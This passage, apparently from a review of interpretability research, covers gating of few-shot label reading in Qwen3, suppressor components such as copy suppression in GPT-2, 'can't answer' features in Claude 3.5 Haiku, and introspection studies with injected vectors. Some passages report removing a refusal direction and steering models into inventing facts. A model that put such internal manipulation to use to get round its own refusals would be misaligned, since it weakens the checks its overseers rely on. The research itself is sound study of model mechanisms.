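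Accuracy alone could not confirm this, because it records only whether the right answer came out on top. A signal that strengthens smoothly can therefore still produce a sudden jump in accuracy. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found such a jump in a different task, continuing patterns of random words such as A-B-A. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy rose from 17 percent with one example to 93 percent with four. Yet the same heads were active from the first example, their contributions grew up to eightfold, and "no stage exhibits discrete onset". To show that label reading has a switch, Gao and Gao needed to find the signal and change it.

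### Pairs that differ in repetition

They wrote pairs of four-example prompts. In one prompt, sentences about an omelet and some pancakes are labeled "foo", praise for a film and a book is labeled "bar", and the last line is about a steak. The other prompt is the same except that the third and fourth labels are "vex" and "baz", so no label repeats. They scored each prompt by its *margin*, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label, measured in nats. A margin of 1 nat means the right label is about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

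Even these minimal pairs differ in more than repetition. The second prompt has four different labels instead of two, and "baz" fits the steak as well as "foo" does. We can't tell from the pairs whether the signal depends on a label repeating or on there being few different labels, so the evidence for repetition has to come from the heads that produce the signal.

Gao and Gao fitted a single direction, which they call the gate direction, in the residual stream at layer 23 of the final arrow, where the model has to answer. Prompts with repeated labels had a projection of about +18 on it and their partners about −21, and the sign was right for every held-out pair. The signal reaches the arrow through heads in layers 20 to 23 that spread their attention evenly over the labels. Patching these heads' values from the partner prompt carried 93 to 100 percent of the difference, while patching their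 keys carried 3 to 10 percent. The heads therefore attend in much the same way in both prompts, and only the content they collect changes.

Part of that content comes from sixteen *duplicate-token heads* in layers 1 to 9, which attend from each label to earlier copies of the same token. The table shows the projection after mean-ablating these heads, the sixteen heads with the highest induction scores, or sixteen random heads.

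| Heads replaced by their mean | Some labels repeat | No label repeats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +18.3 | −20.9 | 39.2 |
| Duplicate-token heads | −0.3 | −19.1 | 18.8 |
| Heads with the highest induction scores | +14.0 | −7.4 | 21.4 |
| Random heads | +17.5 | −21.3 | 38.8 |

The gap is the most useful column because a head whose output is the same in both prompts can't contribute to the difference between them, whatever value the researcher chose. The duplicate-token heads account for about half of the gap, and Gao and Gao do not know where the other half comes from. The induction heads are a possible source, since in the paper's results removing them closes 45 percent of the gap, mainly by raising the signal when no label repeats. The two sets of heads may overlap or depend on each other, so the next step would be to ablate both together.

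The size of the duplicate-token heads' effect is also uncertain. In a later experiment on new prompts, ablating the same sixteen heads lowered the projection only from +18 to +13 and reduced the margin by 0.28 nats. Gao and Gao don't explain why the projection fell less than in the earlier experiment.

### How the sink keeps the read closed

The residual stream at each label token holds the label itself. About twenty middle-layer heads also write the class of the preceding sentence there. Gao and Gao call such a position a *slot*. When they replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class, the margin fell by 2.87 nats, and most of the change passed through the keys at the label tokens. When they instead swapped in a different sentence of the same class, a control of the kind Quirke recommends, the margin changed by only 0.08 nats.

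About ninety heads in the upper layers then act as readers. From the final arrow, each compares the class of the new sentence with the class stored in each slot and copies labels from the slots that match. If these heads behave like an ordinary softmax, the share of attention on matching slots is

m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + R + e^S).

N is the number of slots, n is the number that match, L is the score of a matching slot and S is the score of the sink. Scores are measured relative to non-matching slots, which therefore score 0 and contribute 1 each. R is the combined contribution of all other positions. The formula only regroups the terms of the softmax, but experiments are needed to test whether the same constants describe a head when the prompt changes.

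Suppose a reader attends to four slots, two of which match, with L = 2, R = 3 and S = 5. The matching slots contribute 2·e², or 14.8, and the sink contributes e⁵, or 148. The matching slots get 9 percent of the attention and the sink gets 88 percent. If a signal lowers the sink's score by 3.25, its contribution falls to 5.8. The matching slots now get 58 percent and the sink 23 percent, although nothing in the slots has changed.

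Gao and Gao measured drops of this size. In prompts without repeated labels, they added the gate direction at the final arrow, in the amount that separates the two prompts of a pair. In three strong readers, the sink's score fell by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 relative to the score of the matching slots. A random direction of the same length changed this relative score by at most 0.2. The matching slots' lead over non-matching slots grew by only 0.34 to 0.48, and did not grow at all when they patched in the whole state from the partner prompt. The signal therefore mainly controls whether a reader attends to the slots, and has little influence on which slot it attends to.

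Most readers responded less. Across the wider population, the sink's score fell by 0.74, which would raise attention on the matching slots in the example from 9 to only 16 percent.

Adding the direction also raised the margin. The final arrow comes after all the labels, so a change there can't affect what the model has already stored in the slots. The information must therefore have been in the slots already, even though no label repeated. The heads that write to the slots do so whether or not the gate is open, and the components that read from them are gated. The writers would have looked gated too if judged only by their effect on the answer.

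Next, Gao and Gao tested the route from the signal to the readers. They ablated the duplicate-token heads and added the gate direction to prompts without repeats. They then removed that direction from the query inputs of twenty readers but left it in place everywhere else. Before the removal, the margin was 0.58 nats above its normal value, and the removal cut this rise to 0.43. When they added twice as much of the signal, the removal cut the rise from 0.90 to 0.61. Removing a random direction from the same queries had no effect.

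By this measure, a quarter to a third of the signal's effect on the answer passes through these readers' queries. The share is 35 to 39 percent if we subtract the 0.15 that ablating the duplicate-token heads added by itself. Removing the direction from the queries of every head in layers 23 to 35 reversed no more of the effect than removing it from the twenty heads alone, and removing it from the feed-forward blocks had no specific effect. Gao and Gao could not trace the rest of the signal's effect.

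### What a resting reader writes

A head that attends to a sink can write almost nothing, as in the active-dormant account, or it can send the same content to many positions. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports both cases in image models. The attention patterns looked alike, but the sinks' value vectors were tiny in the first case and of ordinary size in the second. Setting the sink's value to zero had little effect in the first case but mattered in the second.

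The sink in Qwen3-4B does not fit neatly into either group. The model has no special start token, so the sink is the first word of the prompt. Setting its value to zero in the reader layers lowered the margin by 0.33 nats when no label repeated and by a negligible 0.03 when some did. Replacing it with the value from another prompt lowered the margin by 1.50. A resting reader therefore writes a nonzero output, b in the earlier notation, and later components depend on it, so a researcher should not use zero-ablation to represent the readers' "off" state.

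### Where the softmax law holds

Gao and Gao fitted the constants for each head on prompts with twelve examples and two, three, four or six classes. The formula matched the measured attention to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama-3.2-3B. A good fit was not very surprising, because the formula had only four kinds of prompt to match and had two constants that the data could determine separately (R and e^S enter only as a sum).

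Predicting attention on new prompts, with the constants unchanged, was a harder test. When every class had only one slot, the median error in predicting each head's attention was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. For prompts with eighteen examples, the target set in advance was a median error below 0.07. The actual error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, and the formula overestimated attention on the matching slots for more than 90 percent of heads.

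The formula's prediction failed because extra matching slots attracted little extra attention. One Qwen reader put 18 percent of its attention on six matching slots. With nine, the formula predicts up to about 25 percent, but the head put 19 percent on them. The sharpest readers also kept 34 to 36 percent of their attention on the sink at both prompt lengths. Something must be adjusting the scores as the prompt grows, and Gao and Gao can't yet explain what. This eases an earlier worry that a resting head would leak more and more attention in longer texts, although the prompts covered only a narrow range, from twelve to eighteen examples.

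### Many weak heads, and the brakes

Testing one head at a time would have missed most of this mechanism. Ablating any single reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats. Ablating twenty readers together lowered it by 0.74, while ablating twenty random heads raised it by 0.02. No head adds more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Doubling the output of three readers helped but could not make up for the loss of the other seventeen.

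About two dozen other heads, which Gao and Gao call *brakes*, counteract the model's bias towards the label that appeared most recently. Ablating 24 of them raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads. The brakes compensate for the readers' bias towards recent slots, and without them the model favours whichever label came last. Gao and Gao expected fine-tuning on prompts with many examples to strengthen the brakes, because a bias towards recent labels does more harm in such prompts. After 400 training steps the brakes were unchanged, while ablating the readers did about three times as much damage as before.

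The brakes also affect how the model handles labels that already have a meaning. If a prompt labels animals "food" and food "animal", the examples conflict with what the words mean. Across four Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the margin for following the examples rose from −0.03 to +1.05 nats. The brakes' total suppression of the words' ordinary meaning rose from 1.7 to 4.0. The gate was present at all four sizes, but its effect did not grow in this way.

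### A weaker gate in other models

Llama's gate often allows label reading even when no label repeats. Llama produced one of the labels on 67 percent of such prompts, compared with 10 percent for Qwen. Its gate also seems to have a different control. The heads with the highest induction scores keep Llama's middle-layer readers attending to the sink, and ablating those heads raised the margin by about a nat.

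Adding the gate direction raised the margin in all three models, and removing it from the readers' queries reversed part of the increase. The evidence for the earlier link, from the duplicate-token heads to the answer, was weaker. Ablating these heads moved the gate signal in the expected direction in every model, but the margin rose by 0.90 nats in SmolLM3-3B, and in Llama it fell by 0.39 nats without following the signal as predicted. Gao and Gao think the heads carry other information that the ablation also removes. In a trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, ablating them increased the share of prompts without repeats that received a label from 17 to 73 percent, the opposite of what they found in Qwen. There is therefore good evidence that a repeated label opens the read in Qwen, but the heads' role in detecting the repeat does not generalize across models.

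They also tested when a gate develops by training small transformers of 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task. In two of the three training sets, looking up the label always gave the right answer, and all six models trained on these sets learned the task without developing a gate. In the third set, prompts without repeats had an unpredictable answer, so lookup was useful only when a label had repeated. Four of five models learned this task, and all four developed a signal for repetition. The margin in these four models was about 9 nats with repeats and 2 without. This experiment controls the cause directly. It also suggests that large models may have the gate because, in ordinary text, a set of labels that never repeats is weak evidence that there is a rule to follow.

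### How the reference value changed the circuit test

Gao and Gao also tested whether the heads they had named were enough to produce the answer. They kept 67 named heads at the final arrow, along with the late feed-forward blocks, and replaced the output of every other head there. When they replaced each output with that head's average over ordinary text, the named heads did no better than a random set or no heads at all. This average was 2.5 times further from the heads' actual output than their average over the test prompts was. Replacing about a thousand heads this way gave the later layers a state unlike those they normally process.

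They then took the replacement values from similar few-shot prompts, but the code had a bug. The dataset stored each prompt twice in a row with different pairs of labels, and the code took its "random" replacement from the next entry. That entry had the same sentences and the same assignment of examples to classes, so the replacement supplied some of the information the test was meant to remove. With 79 named heads, the margin for "foo" and "bar" seemed to be 0.49 nats above the intact model's. After they matched the prompts correctly, it was 0.28 nats below the intact model's 0.55. With a random set of heads, it was 0.65 below.

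In another dataset, the next entry had the same sentences with the labels swapped, so the same mistake inserted the opposite answer and made the circuit look worse. The mistake could therefore bias the result in either direction. A replacement for testing a gate should come from a prompt that is similar in every respect except the information under test.

A larger set of 189 heads is enough to find the right label, but on their own these heads make the model far more confident than normal. They raised the margin 0.89 nats above the intact model's because many of the heads left out normally reduce it.

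### Telling a switch from a slope

Changing a signal in steps can show whether a gated component responds to its trigger gradually or switches abruptly between two levels. The same test separated backup heads from constant counterweights. For the label gate, a dose of 1 changes the signal by the natural difference between the two prompts of a pair.

The researcher's choice of what to plot matters because softmax can make a gradual change look abrupt. In the earlier example, suppose the sink's score falls in exact proportion to the dose, by 3.25 per full dose.

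| Dose | Sink score | Attention on matching slots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.75 | 58% |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 71% |
| 2 | −1.5 | 74% |

The score falls in a straight line, while attention rises steeply and then levels off. Word probabilities behave the same way. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that adding a vector in growing amounts produces an S-shaped curve for the probability of a concept even in a simple linear model, which contains no switch. They also showed that at very large doses a transformer's output stops depending on the prompt, so a plateau there is not evidence for or against a gate. It is therefore better to plot scores before softmax and to keep most doses between 0 and 1.

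In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) compared the effect of steering vectors in ordinary chat and in tool-using agents. In all five cases that allowed a comparison, the effect was larger in the agent at one dose and smaller at another. Measurements at a single dose can't show whether the dose-response curve has moved sideways or become taller. Pinto fits a curve only with at least five doses that span a fourfold range and lie on both sides of the midpoint.

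Each dose also needs a control, because a threshold along the gate direction would mean little if random directions of the same length had a similar one. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) measured how far a researcher has to push the residual stream before later layers respond beyond a set level. The distance depended on the direction, but more than one direction had a threshold. Another option is to move gradually from one real activation to another, as *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) did in 50 steps between the activations of two prompts. For the label gate, the two ends could be the states at the final arrow in a matched pair.

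The researcher should also plot each prompt separately, because if every prompt switches abruptly but at a different dose, the average will look like a smooth slope. Biologists have the same problem with populations of cells. *Stat5 Signaling Specifies Basal versus Stress Erythropoietic Responses* reports that in developing red blood cells, the number of cells that responded varied widely, while the strength of each cell's response stayed about the same.

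Gao and Gao tested one and two doses of the signal in four sizes of Qwen3. They added it to prompts without repeats and removed it from prompts with repeats. The table gives the change in the margin, in nats.

| Parameters | Add 1 dose | Add 2 doses | Remove 1 dose | Remove 2 doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | +1.75 | +1.96 | −1.35 | −2.87 |
| 1.7 billion | +0.95 | +1.71 | −0.69 | −1.68 |
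| 4 billion | +0.25 | +0.78 | −0.72 | −1.80 |
| 8 billion | +1.11 | +1.10 | −1.07 | −3.02 |

If the signal were a clean switch, one dose should turn label reading fully on or off, and a second should add almost nothing. Adding the signal fits this pattern in the largest model and comes close in the smallest, but not in the other two. Removing the signal doesn't fit it in any model, because the second dose always lowered the margin by more than the first. The second dose pushes the state beyond its natural value for prompts without repeats, so some of the damage may be unrelated to the gate. Gao and Gao report random-direction controls for adding the signal but not for removing it.

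Their work on the small trained models shows that too large a push can easily mislead. In an early version, they used a fixed push several times larger than the natural difference, and a random direction of that size also destroyed the margin. They got a usable result only after they set the size of the push from the measured difference.

The readers' scores in Qwen3-4B seem to change gradually rather than at a threshold. Across the wider population, the sink's score fell by 0.74 with one dose and 1.41 with two, which is nearly proportional to the dose. The evidence best supports the view that the readers are gated by a graded control, which softmax makes steeper. Measurements at two doses can't rule out a threshold below one dose, where the natural transition would lie.

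Varying the prompt text would test that range without adding a vector. The heads that carry the signal to the arrow spread their attention evenly over the labels, so the signal should depend on the share of labels that repeat an earlier one. With four examples, that share is one in four if one label appears twice and the others once, and two in four if two labels appear twice each. With twelve examples and two labels appearing six times each, it is ten in twelve. If the projection on the gate direction rises steadily across these prompts, the signal is graded before it reaches the readers. If it jumps at the first repeat and then stays level, something earlier in the model acts as the switch.

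## Suppressing components: constant, conditional, or on by default

The brake heads in the few-shot circuit lower the score of an answer. A component like this may lower the score on every input, only when something else in the model is promoting the answer, or by default until another signal releases the answer. With a default suppressor, the model gives an answer it should have withheld if the releasing signal appears at the wrong time.

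### Why correlations cannot separate the three cases

Suppose one component raises the logit of "Paris" by 3 on half of all prompts, and a suppressor lowers it by 2 on exactly those prompts. The logit is then still 1 higher when the suppressor is active than when it is not. A researcher who only correlated the suppressor's activity with the logit would conclude that the suppressor promotes "Paris". A constant suppressor would lower "Paris" on every prompt, but its activity would not correlate with anything because it never varies.

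Defaults are also hard to recognise because a context-triggered component can show the same activity. For example, a chatbot's "I don't know" feature may be on until the model recognises a name, or an unfamiliar name may switch it on. If every test question names a person, both explanations predict the same activity. A researcher can test them by removing the recognition signal from a question about a famous person. The feature should come back on if it is on by default, but stay off if unfamiliarity triggers it, because nothing has signalled an unfamiliar name.

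Intervening on the upstream signal can therefore distinguish the cases. In the table, the suppressor lowers an answer's logit by 2 whenever it is active. "The signal" is whatever the researcher suspects of controlling the suppressor. In the second row, this is the promotion of the answer, and in the third, it is the releasing signal.

| Case | Supply the signal | Remove the signal | Change in the logit when the suppressor is ablated, without / with the signal |
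|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | No change in output | No change in output | +2 / +2 |
| Active when the answer is promoted | Switches on | Switches off | 0 / +2 |
| On by default | Switches off | Switches on | +2 / 0 |

The last column requires four runs, with the signal present or absent and the suppressor intact or ablated. If F is the answer's logit, the researcher calculates

interaction = [F(signal, ablated) − F(signal, intact)] − [F(no signal, ablated) − F(no signal, intact)].

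The result is 0 for the constant suppressor, +2 for the conditional one and −2 for the default. In the "Paris" example, it is (3 − 1) − (0 − 0) = 2. Each bracket compares runs with the same signal, because the signal often changes the answer by itself. The ablation should set the suppressor to zero or to a value known to be "off", not to its mean.

The researcher also has to record the suppressor's own output, to rule out a downstream component whose response to that output depends on context. A component may also have more than one input, so it could be on by default and become even more active when a trigger appears. Testing for that requires a baseline with neither the trigger nor the releasing signal.

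### Copy suppression

The best-studied suppressor is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (L10H7). Researchers first noticed heads of this kind on narrow tasks. In the "Mary and John" task, a few heads consistently lowered the score of the correct name. In repeated sequences of random tokens, some heads lowered the score of the token that had come next the first time, which is the opposite of induction. It was unclear why a trained model would contain heads that make the right answer less likely.

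McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found one rule that covers both tasks. If earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, L10H7 attends to the earlier appearance and lowers that token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. In the "Mary and John" task, the correct name always appears earlier in the text and earlier layers predict it. The condition therefore holds on every prompt, so the head seems to suppress the correct answer all the time.

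They checked the rule on ordinary text from OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5 percent of predictions where the head had the greatest effect, which accounted for half of its total benefit to the model. In 80 percent of the sampled cases, all three steps were visible: the suppressed token was among the ten most likely predictions at the head's input, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits it lowered most.

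McDougall and colleagues used the head's weights to calculate how it would change every logit if it attended only to one given token. For 84.7 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the", whose earlier appearance gives little reason to predict them again.

To study where the head attends, the researchers gave it a query containing only the direction that raises one token's logit, and compared this query with the keys for all tokens. For 95.7 percent of the vocabulary, the best match was the key for the same token. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent tokens at the input and to score them at the output, but this similarity doesn't explain the result, because the match was much weaker when the researchers built the query from the token's own early representation. The head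 is therefore triggered when the query encodes the model's prediction of a token and the key encodes an earlier appearance of that token.

### What the 76.9 percent figure measures

McDougall and colleagues report that copy suppression explains 76.9 percent of what L10H7 does. To get this figure, they removed everything from the head's output that copy suppression does not need. The output is a sum of one vector for each position the head attends to. They kept only the vectors from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the others with their means. From each vector that remained, they kept only the part that lowered the logit of the token at that position. They then calculated

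share explained = 1 − D(stripped-down head) / D(mean-ablated head),

where D is the average KL divergence from the model's normal predictions, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If mean-ablating the head moved the predictions by 0.0100, the stripped-down head would move them by 0.0023. Both measurements cover only the head's direct effect on the logits, which is most of its effect on the model's loss. Restricting only the positions preserved 95.2 percent of the effect, and restricting only what the head could write preserved 81.1 percent, so most of the unexplained part lies in what the head writes.

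When the effect was measured by the absolute change in the model's loss, the same stripped-down head preserved only 45 percent of it. L10H7 scored highest, but similar restrictions preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so the baseline is well above zero.

This test also takes the head's attention pattern as given. It shows that the head's important contributions come from tokens the model is predicting, but not that the head attends to those tokens because they are predicted. In a stricter test, the researchers recalculated the attention using only the parts of the residual stream that predict tokens present in the text. This preserved 25 percent of the effect. The figure rose to 61 percent after they included related words and fitted a scale and an offset for each token.

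### Where the condition ends

Two experiments on the "Mary and John" task changed the promoting signal directly. Normally, L10H7 attends much more to the correct name than to the other one. Replacing the input it receives from the three name-copying heads with activations from prompts about unrelated names reduced this difference in attention to 0.08, so the head needs the promoting signal to pick out the correct name. Adding increasing amounts of one copying head's output to the query raised attention to the correct name. These tests fit the second row of the table, but they cover only one task.

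It is less clear when the head suppresses tokens in ordinary text, and McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain exactly when it acts or how strongly. They chose the 5 percent cut-off themselves, so it does not show how confident a prediction has to be before the head suppresses it. The match between tokens is also looser than the rule suggests. In 42 percent of the cases they examined, the token the head attended to was among the ten most suppressed but not the most suppressed. In those cases, the most suppressed token was usually a related form, such as "prison" when the text contained "prisons".

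The head also responds to something besides the prediction. In the name task, the part of the query that doesn't directly predict the name contributed slightly more to the head's preference for attending to it than the part that does. The researchers don't know what the first part represents.

A sweep over ordinary text could map when L10H7 suppresses a word. The researcher would take pairs of texts with and without the word, and add the direction that predicts it to the head's query in small steps. If suppression requires both the prediction and the word's presence in the text, the head should lower the word's logit only in texts that contain the word or a close relative. The step at which suppression begins would show how strong the prediction has to be.

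### The "can't answer" default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a suppressor in Claude 3.5 Haiku that appears to be on by default. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it can't find a record of him. The researchers traced this response with an attribution graph, which maps how sparse features influence one another on a single prompt. The graph comes from a simplified replacement for the model, so they tested its predictions by intervening on the original.

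A group of "can't answer" features drives the apology. The main evidence that they are on by default is that they receive direct input from features active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant. "Unknown name" features add to the activity of the "can't answer" features. They respond to the name's tokens and to a general first-name feature, so they also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

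When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These weaken or turn off the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". The default applies only within a conversation. If the prompt is the start of a sentence, "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continues with "Pickleball".

When the researchers supplied the releasing signal by activating the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they removed the signal by inhibiting those features on the question about Jordan, the model sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Both results are in the direction expected if the suppressing component is on by default.

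The evidence is weaker on how the circuit works at normal strength, because the interventions had to be large compared with the features' natural activity. Activating the "unknown name" features was also not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those.

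This circuit may explain some hallucinations. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were weakly active. When the researchers strongly inhibited them, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually refused.

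The model normally apologises when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, and none of these "known answer" features are active. Activating them made the model invent a paper, and activating them more strongly increased the effect. Recognising a name seems to let the model answer even when it doesn't know the fact in question. A test set of only very famous and completely unknown people would not reveal this, because the model would know the answer whenever it recognised the name.

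### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found features for recognised and unrecognised names in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. For every sparse feature, they then calculated

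separation = share of known entities where it is active − share of unknown entities where it is active,

or the reverse for unknown entities. They chose the features whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest, so a feature that worked only for films would not qualify. In Gemma 2 2B, the best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented title "20 Angry Men".

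To find features specific to names, they excluded any that were active on more than 2 percent of random tokens. This filter would have removed a feature that was on for most text and switched off only for known entities. The "unknown" feature they selected could still be on by default for names, but its activity on known and unknown entities doesn't show whether unfamiliarity turns it on or recognition turns it off.

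They next tested whether these features affect refusals, using 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" feature to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made it refuse almost every question. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly. For example, the model normally declined to answer a question about an invented player called Wilson Brown, but it made up details about him when the "known" feature was added. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector, so these results show the directions' effects at extreme strength.

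A removal experiment avoids that problem. The researchers changed every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction. Refusals fell sharply, which is good evidence that the model normally uses the direction to decline questions about unknown entities. The effects were similar but smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama.

The features also affect whether the model looks up the facts. In Gemma 2 2B, certain later heads copy facts from the name to the end of the question, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature at the name reduced this attention, even for famous names, while adding the "known" feature increased it. The "unknown" feature can therefore suppress an answer by making a refusal more likely and the facts harder for later heads to retrieve.

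Ferrando and colleagues measured refusals and attention after these interventions. A researcher could test whether the "unknown" feature is on by default by removing the "known" direction in an earlier layer and recording the "unknown" feature's activity on famous names. If the activity rises, recognition normally suppresses the feature, as the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest.

### A default "No" about injected vectors

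Two studies from 2026 examine suppression by adding a steering vector for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's residual stream and asking the model whether it detects an injected thought. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 500 concepts, mostly on Gemma 3 27B. When they added the vector at layer 37 of 62, the model reported an injection in about 38 percent of trials. It never reported one when they added no vector.

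They looked for the cause in the feed-forward blocks, using transcoders, which approximate a block's computation with sparse features. They selected the 200 features that most strongly promoted "No" over "Yes" at the last token before the answer, and called them gates. This selection favours features that are active and push towards "No", so being a gate is only weak evidence that a feature is on by default. The gates' response to injection is better evidence. Many are most active when nothing has been injected, and become less active whether the researchers add a concept vector or subtract it.

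Several upstream features can produce this pattern together, though a single feature that responds to one direction can't. Suppose a gate's activity is 5 without an injection. Adding a vector activates one upstream feature, which lowers the gate's activity to 2, and subtracting the vector activates another, which lowers it to 1. Macar and colleagues call these upstream features *evidence carriers*. There are hundreds of thousands of candidates, most of them in the layers just after the injection, and no small group of them has much effect on detection.

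To remove the releasing signal, the researchers ablated all the evidence carriers for the strongest gate, in layer 45, with the injected vector present. For the six concepts shown, the gate's activity rose from about 1,700–2,300 to about 3,800–5,950. They also changed the gates themselves. In this study, ablating a feature means setting it to its value without an injection, so ablating a gate turns it back on. Together with the normal runs, these results cover the four combinations.

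| | Gates at their values without an injection | Gates at their values with an injection |
|---|---|---|
| No vector injected | 0% report an injection | Up to 25.1% |
| Vector injected | 10.1% | 39.5% |

Lowering the gates without injecting anything produces up to 64 percent of the normal detection rate. Restoring them during an injection reduces the detection rate by 74 percent. The gates are therefore a large part of the mechanism, but the injection also affects the answer in another way. As a control, the researchers reset the 200 features that most promoted "Yes", which made no meaningful difference.

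This is stronger evidence for a default than the experiments on known and unknown entities. The researchers recorded the suppressors in their resting state, identified what turns them down, and showed that they recover when that signal is gone. However, the strongest gate's activity correlates only weakly with detection across concepts (−0.23).

The default seems to come mainly from post-training. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 42 percent of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one, and the strongest gate's pattern was much weaker in that version. The post-trained model also has a separate suppressor, a direction involved in refusing harmful requests. Removing it raised detection of weaker injections from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false reports from 0 to 7.3 percent. The gate's pattern persisted after the removal, so the gates are not just part of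 the refusal mechanism.

The researchers also trained a single vector and added it to the model on every trial. On new concepts, it raised detection by 75 percentage points without causing any false reports. The vector is constant, but its effect on the answer depends on whether there is something to detect.

### Gate heads with an unknown resting state

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a more tightly controlled task. The prompt lists ten labelled words, and the researchers add a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model must answer with the label of the affected word or with "none". The researchers score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't use its own earlier output as a clue. They tested versions of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, using concepts that each model had been relatively good at locating.

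The researchers searched the middle layers for the 32 heads whose outputs most influenced whether the model reported a position, and called these *gate heads*. In one search, they looked for heads that increase such reports when their outputs are copied from an injected run into a clean run. In the other, they looked for heads that reduce reports when their outputs are copied from a clean run into an injected run. Of the 32 heads, 16 to 18 appeared in the results of both independent searches. The table shows how often each model reported any position, right or wrong.

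| Model | Clean run | Clean run, gate outputs from injected run | Injected run, gate outputs from clean run | Injected run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.6% | 41.8% | 18.5% | 62.3% |
| Llama | 37.2% | 69.3% | 39.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma | 12.2% | 62.6% | 19.3% | 76.2% |

One or two *router heads* in a later layer affect which position the model names. To separate their role from that of the gate heads, the researchers took the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. Qwen named the router heads' word in 38.0 percent of trials and the gate heads' word in 2.9 percent. Results in the other models were similar.

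In another test, the router outputs came from an injected run while the gate heads kept their clean outputs. The models still answered "none" in 54 to 76 percent of trials, compared with 24 to 38 percent in normal injected runs. Position information alone is therefore not enough to restore normal reporting.

These experiments show that the gate heads' outputs affect whether the model reports a position, but not that the heads are off by default. If a head's output is b in a clean run and b + g in an injected run, copying the output from one run into the other adds or subtracts g, and the resting output b cancels out, as it does in mean-ablation. Suppose one head's contribution in favour of reporting rises from 0 to 2 when there is an injection, while another's rises from −2 to 0 because it suppresses reports by default and then stops. The two heads would give identical results in the table.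 Zou and colleagues define gate heads by the effect of changing their outputs, so the term applies in either case.

Their other measurements make it unlikely that the typical gate head is off in clean runs because nearly all its attention goes to a sink. They report the length of each head's attention pattern (the square root of the sum of its squared weights), which can't be smaller than the largest weight. For the heads from the first search, the average length in injected runs was 0.37 in Qwen and Llama and 0.46 in Gemma, and the average change from clean runs was between 0.05 and 0.16. The largest weight in a clean run therefore averages at most 0.45 in Qwen, 0.42 in Llama and 0.62 in Gemma, compared with 0.95 for a dormant head with 95 percent of its attention on a sink. These heads could still write very little in clean runs if the positions they attend to have small value vectors.

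An injection affects the gate heads mainly by changing the values they read, rather than where they attend. Repetition does the same to the heads that carry the label signal to the final arrow. In Qwen, removing the part of the gate heads' output that came from changed values cut correct answers from 48.3 to 4.4 percent, while removing the part that came from changed attention cut them only to 38.8 percent. Gemma showed the same pattern, and in Llama both effects were smaller.

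The two studies also differ on which components matter. In Macar and colleagues' experiments, removing whole attention layers had little effect on detection, while one feed-forward block was important. The difference may come from the task. Zou and colleagues add the vector at a single earlier word, so attention has to carry information about it to the position where the model answers. They did not study how feed-forward blocks then process that information. Both mechanisms could exist in the same model, with attention heads carrying the information and feed-forward features suppressing the report. A researcher could test this by copying the gate heads' outputs from a run with the injected vector into a clean run and measuring whether the features that promote "none" become less active.

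Testing whether the gate heads are on by default would take one more ablation. In clean runs, the researcher would set the heads' outputs to zero and, separately, to their averages over ordinary text, and do the same with random heads from the same layers as a control. If the gate heads suppress reports by default, false reports should become more common, but if they are off in clean runs, almost nothing should change.

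## Fine-tuned behaviour: a constant shift or a learned condition

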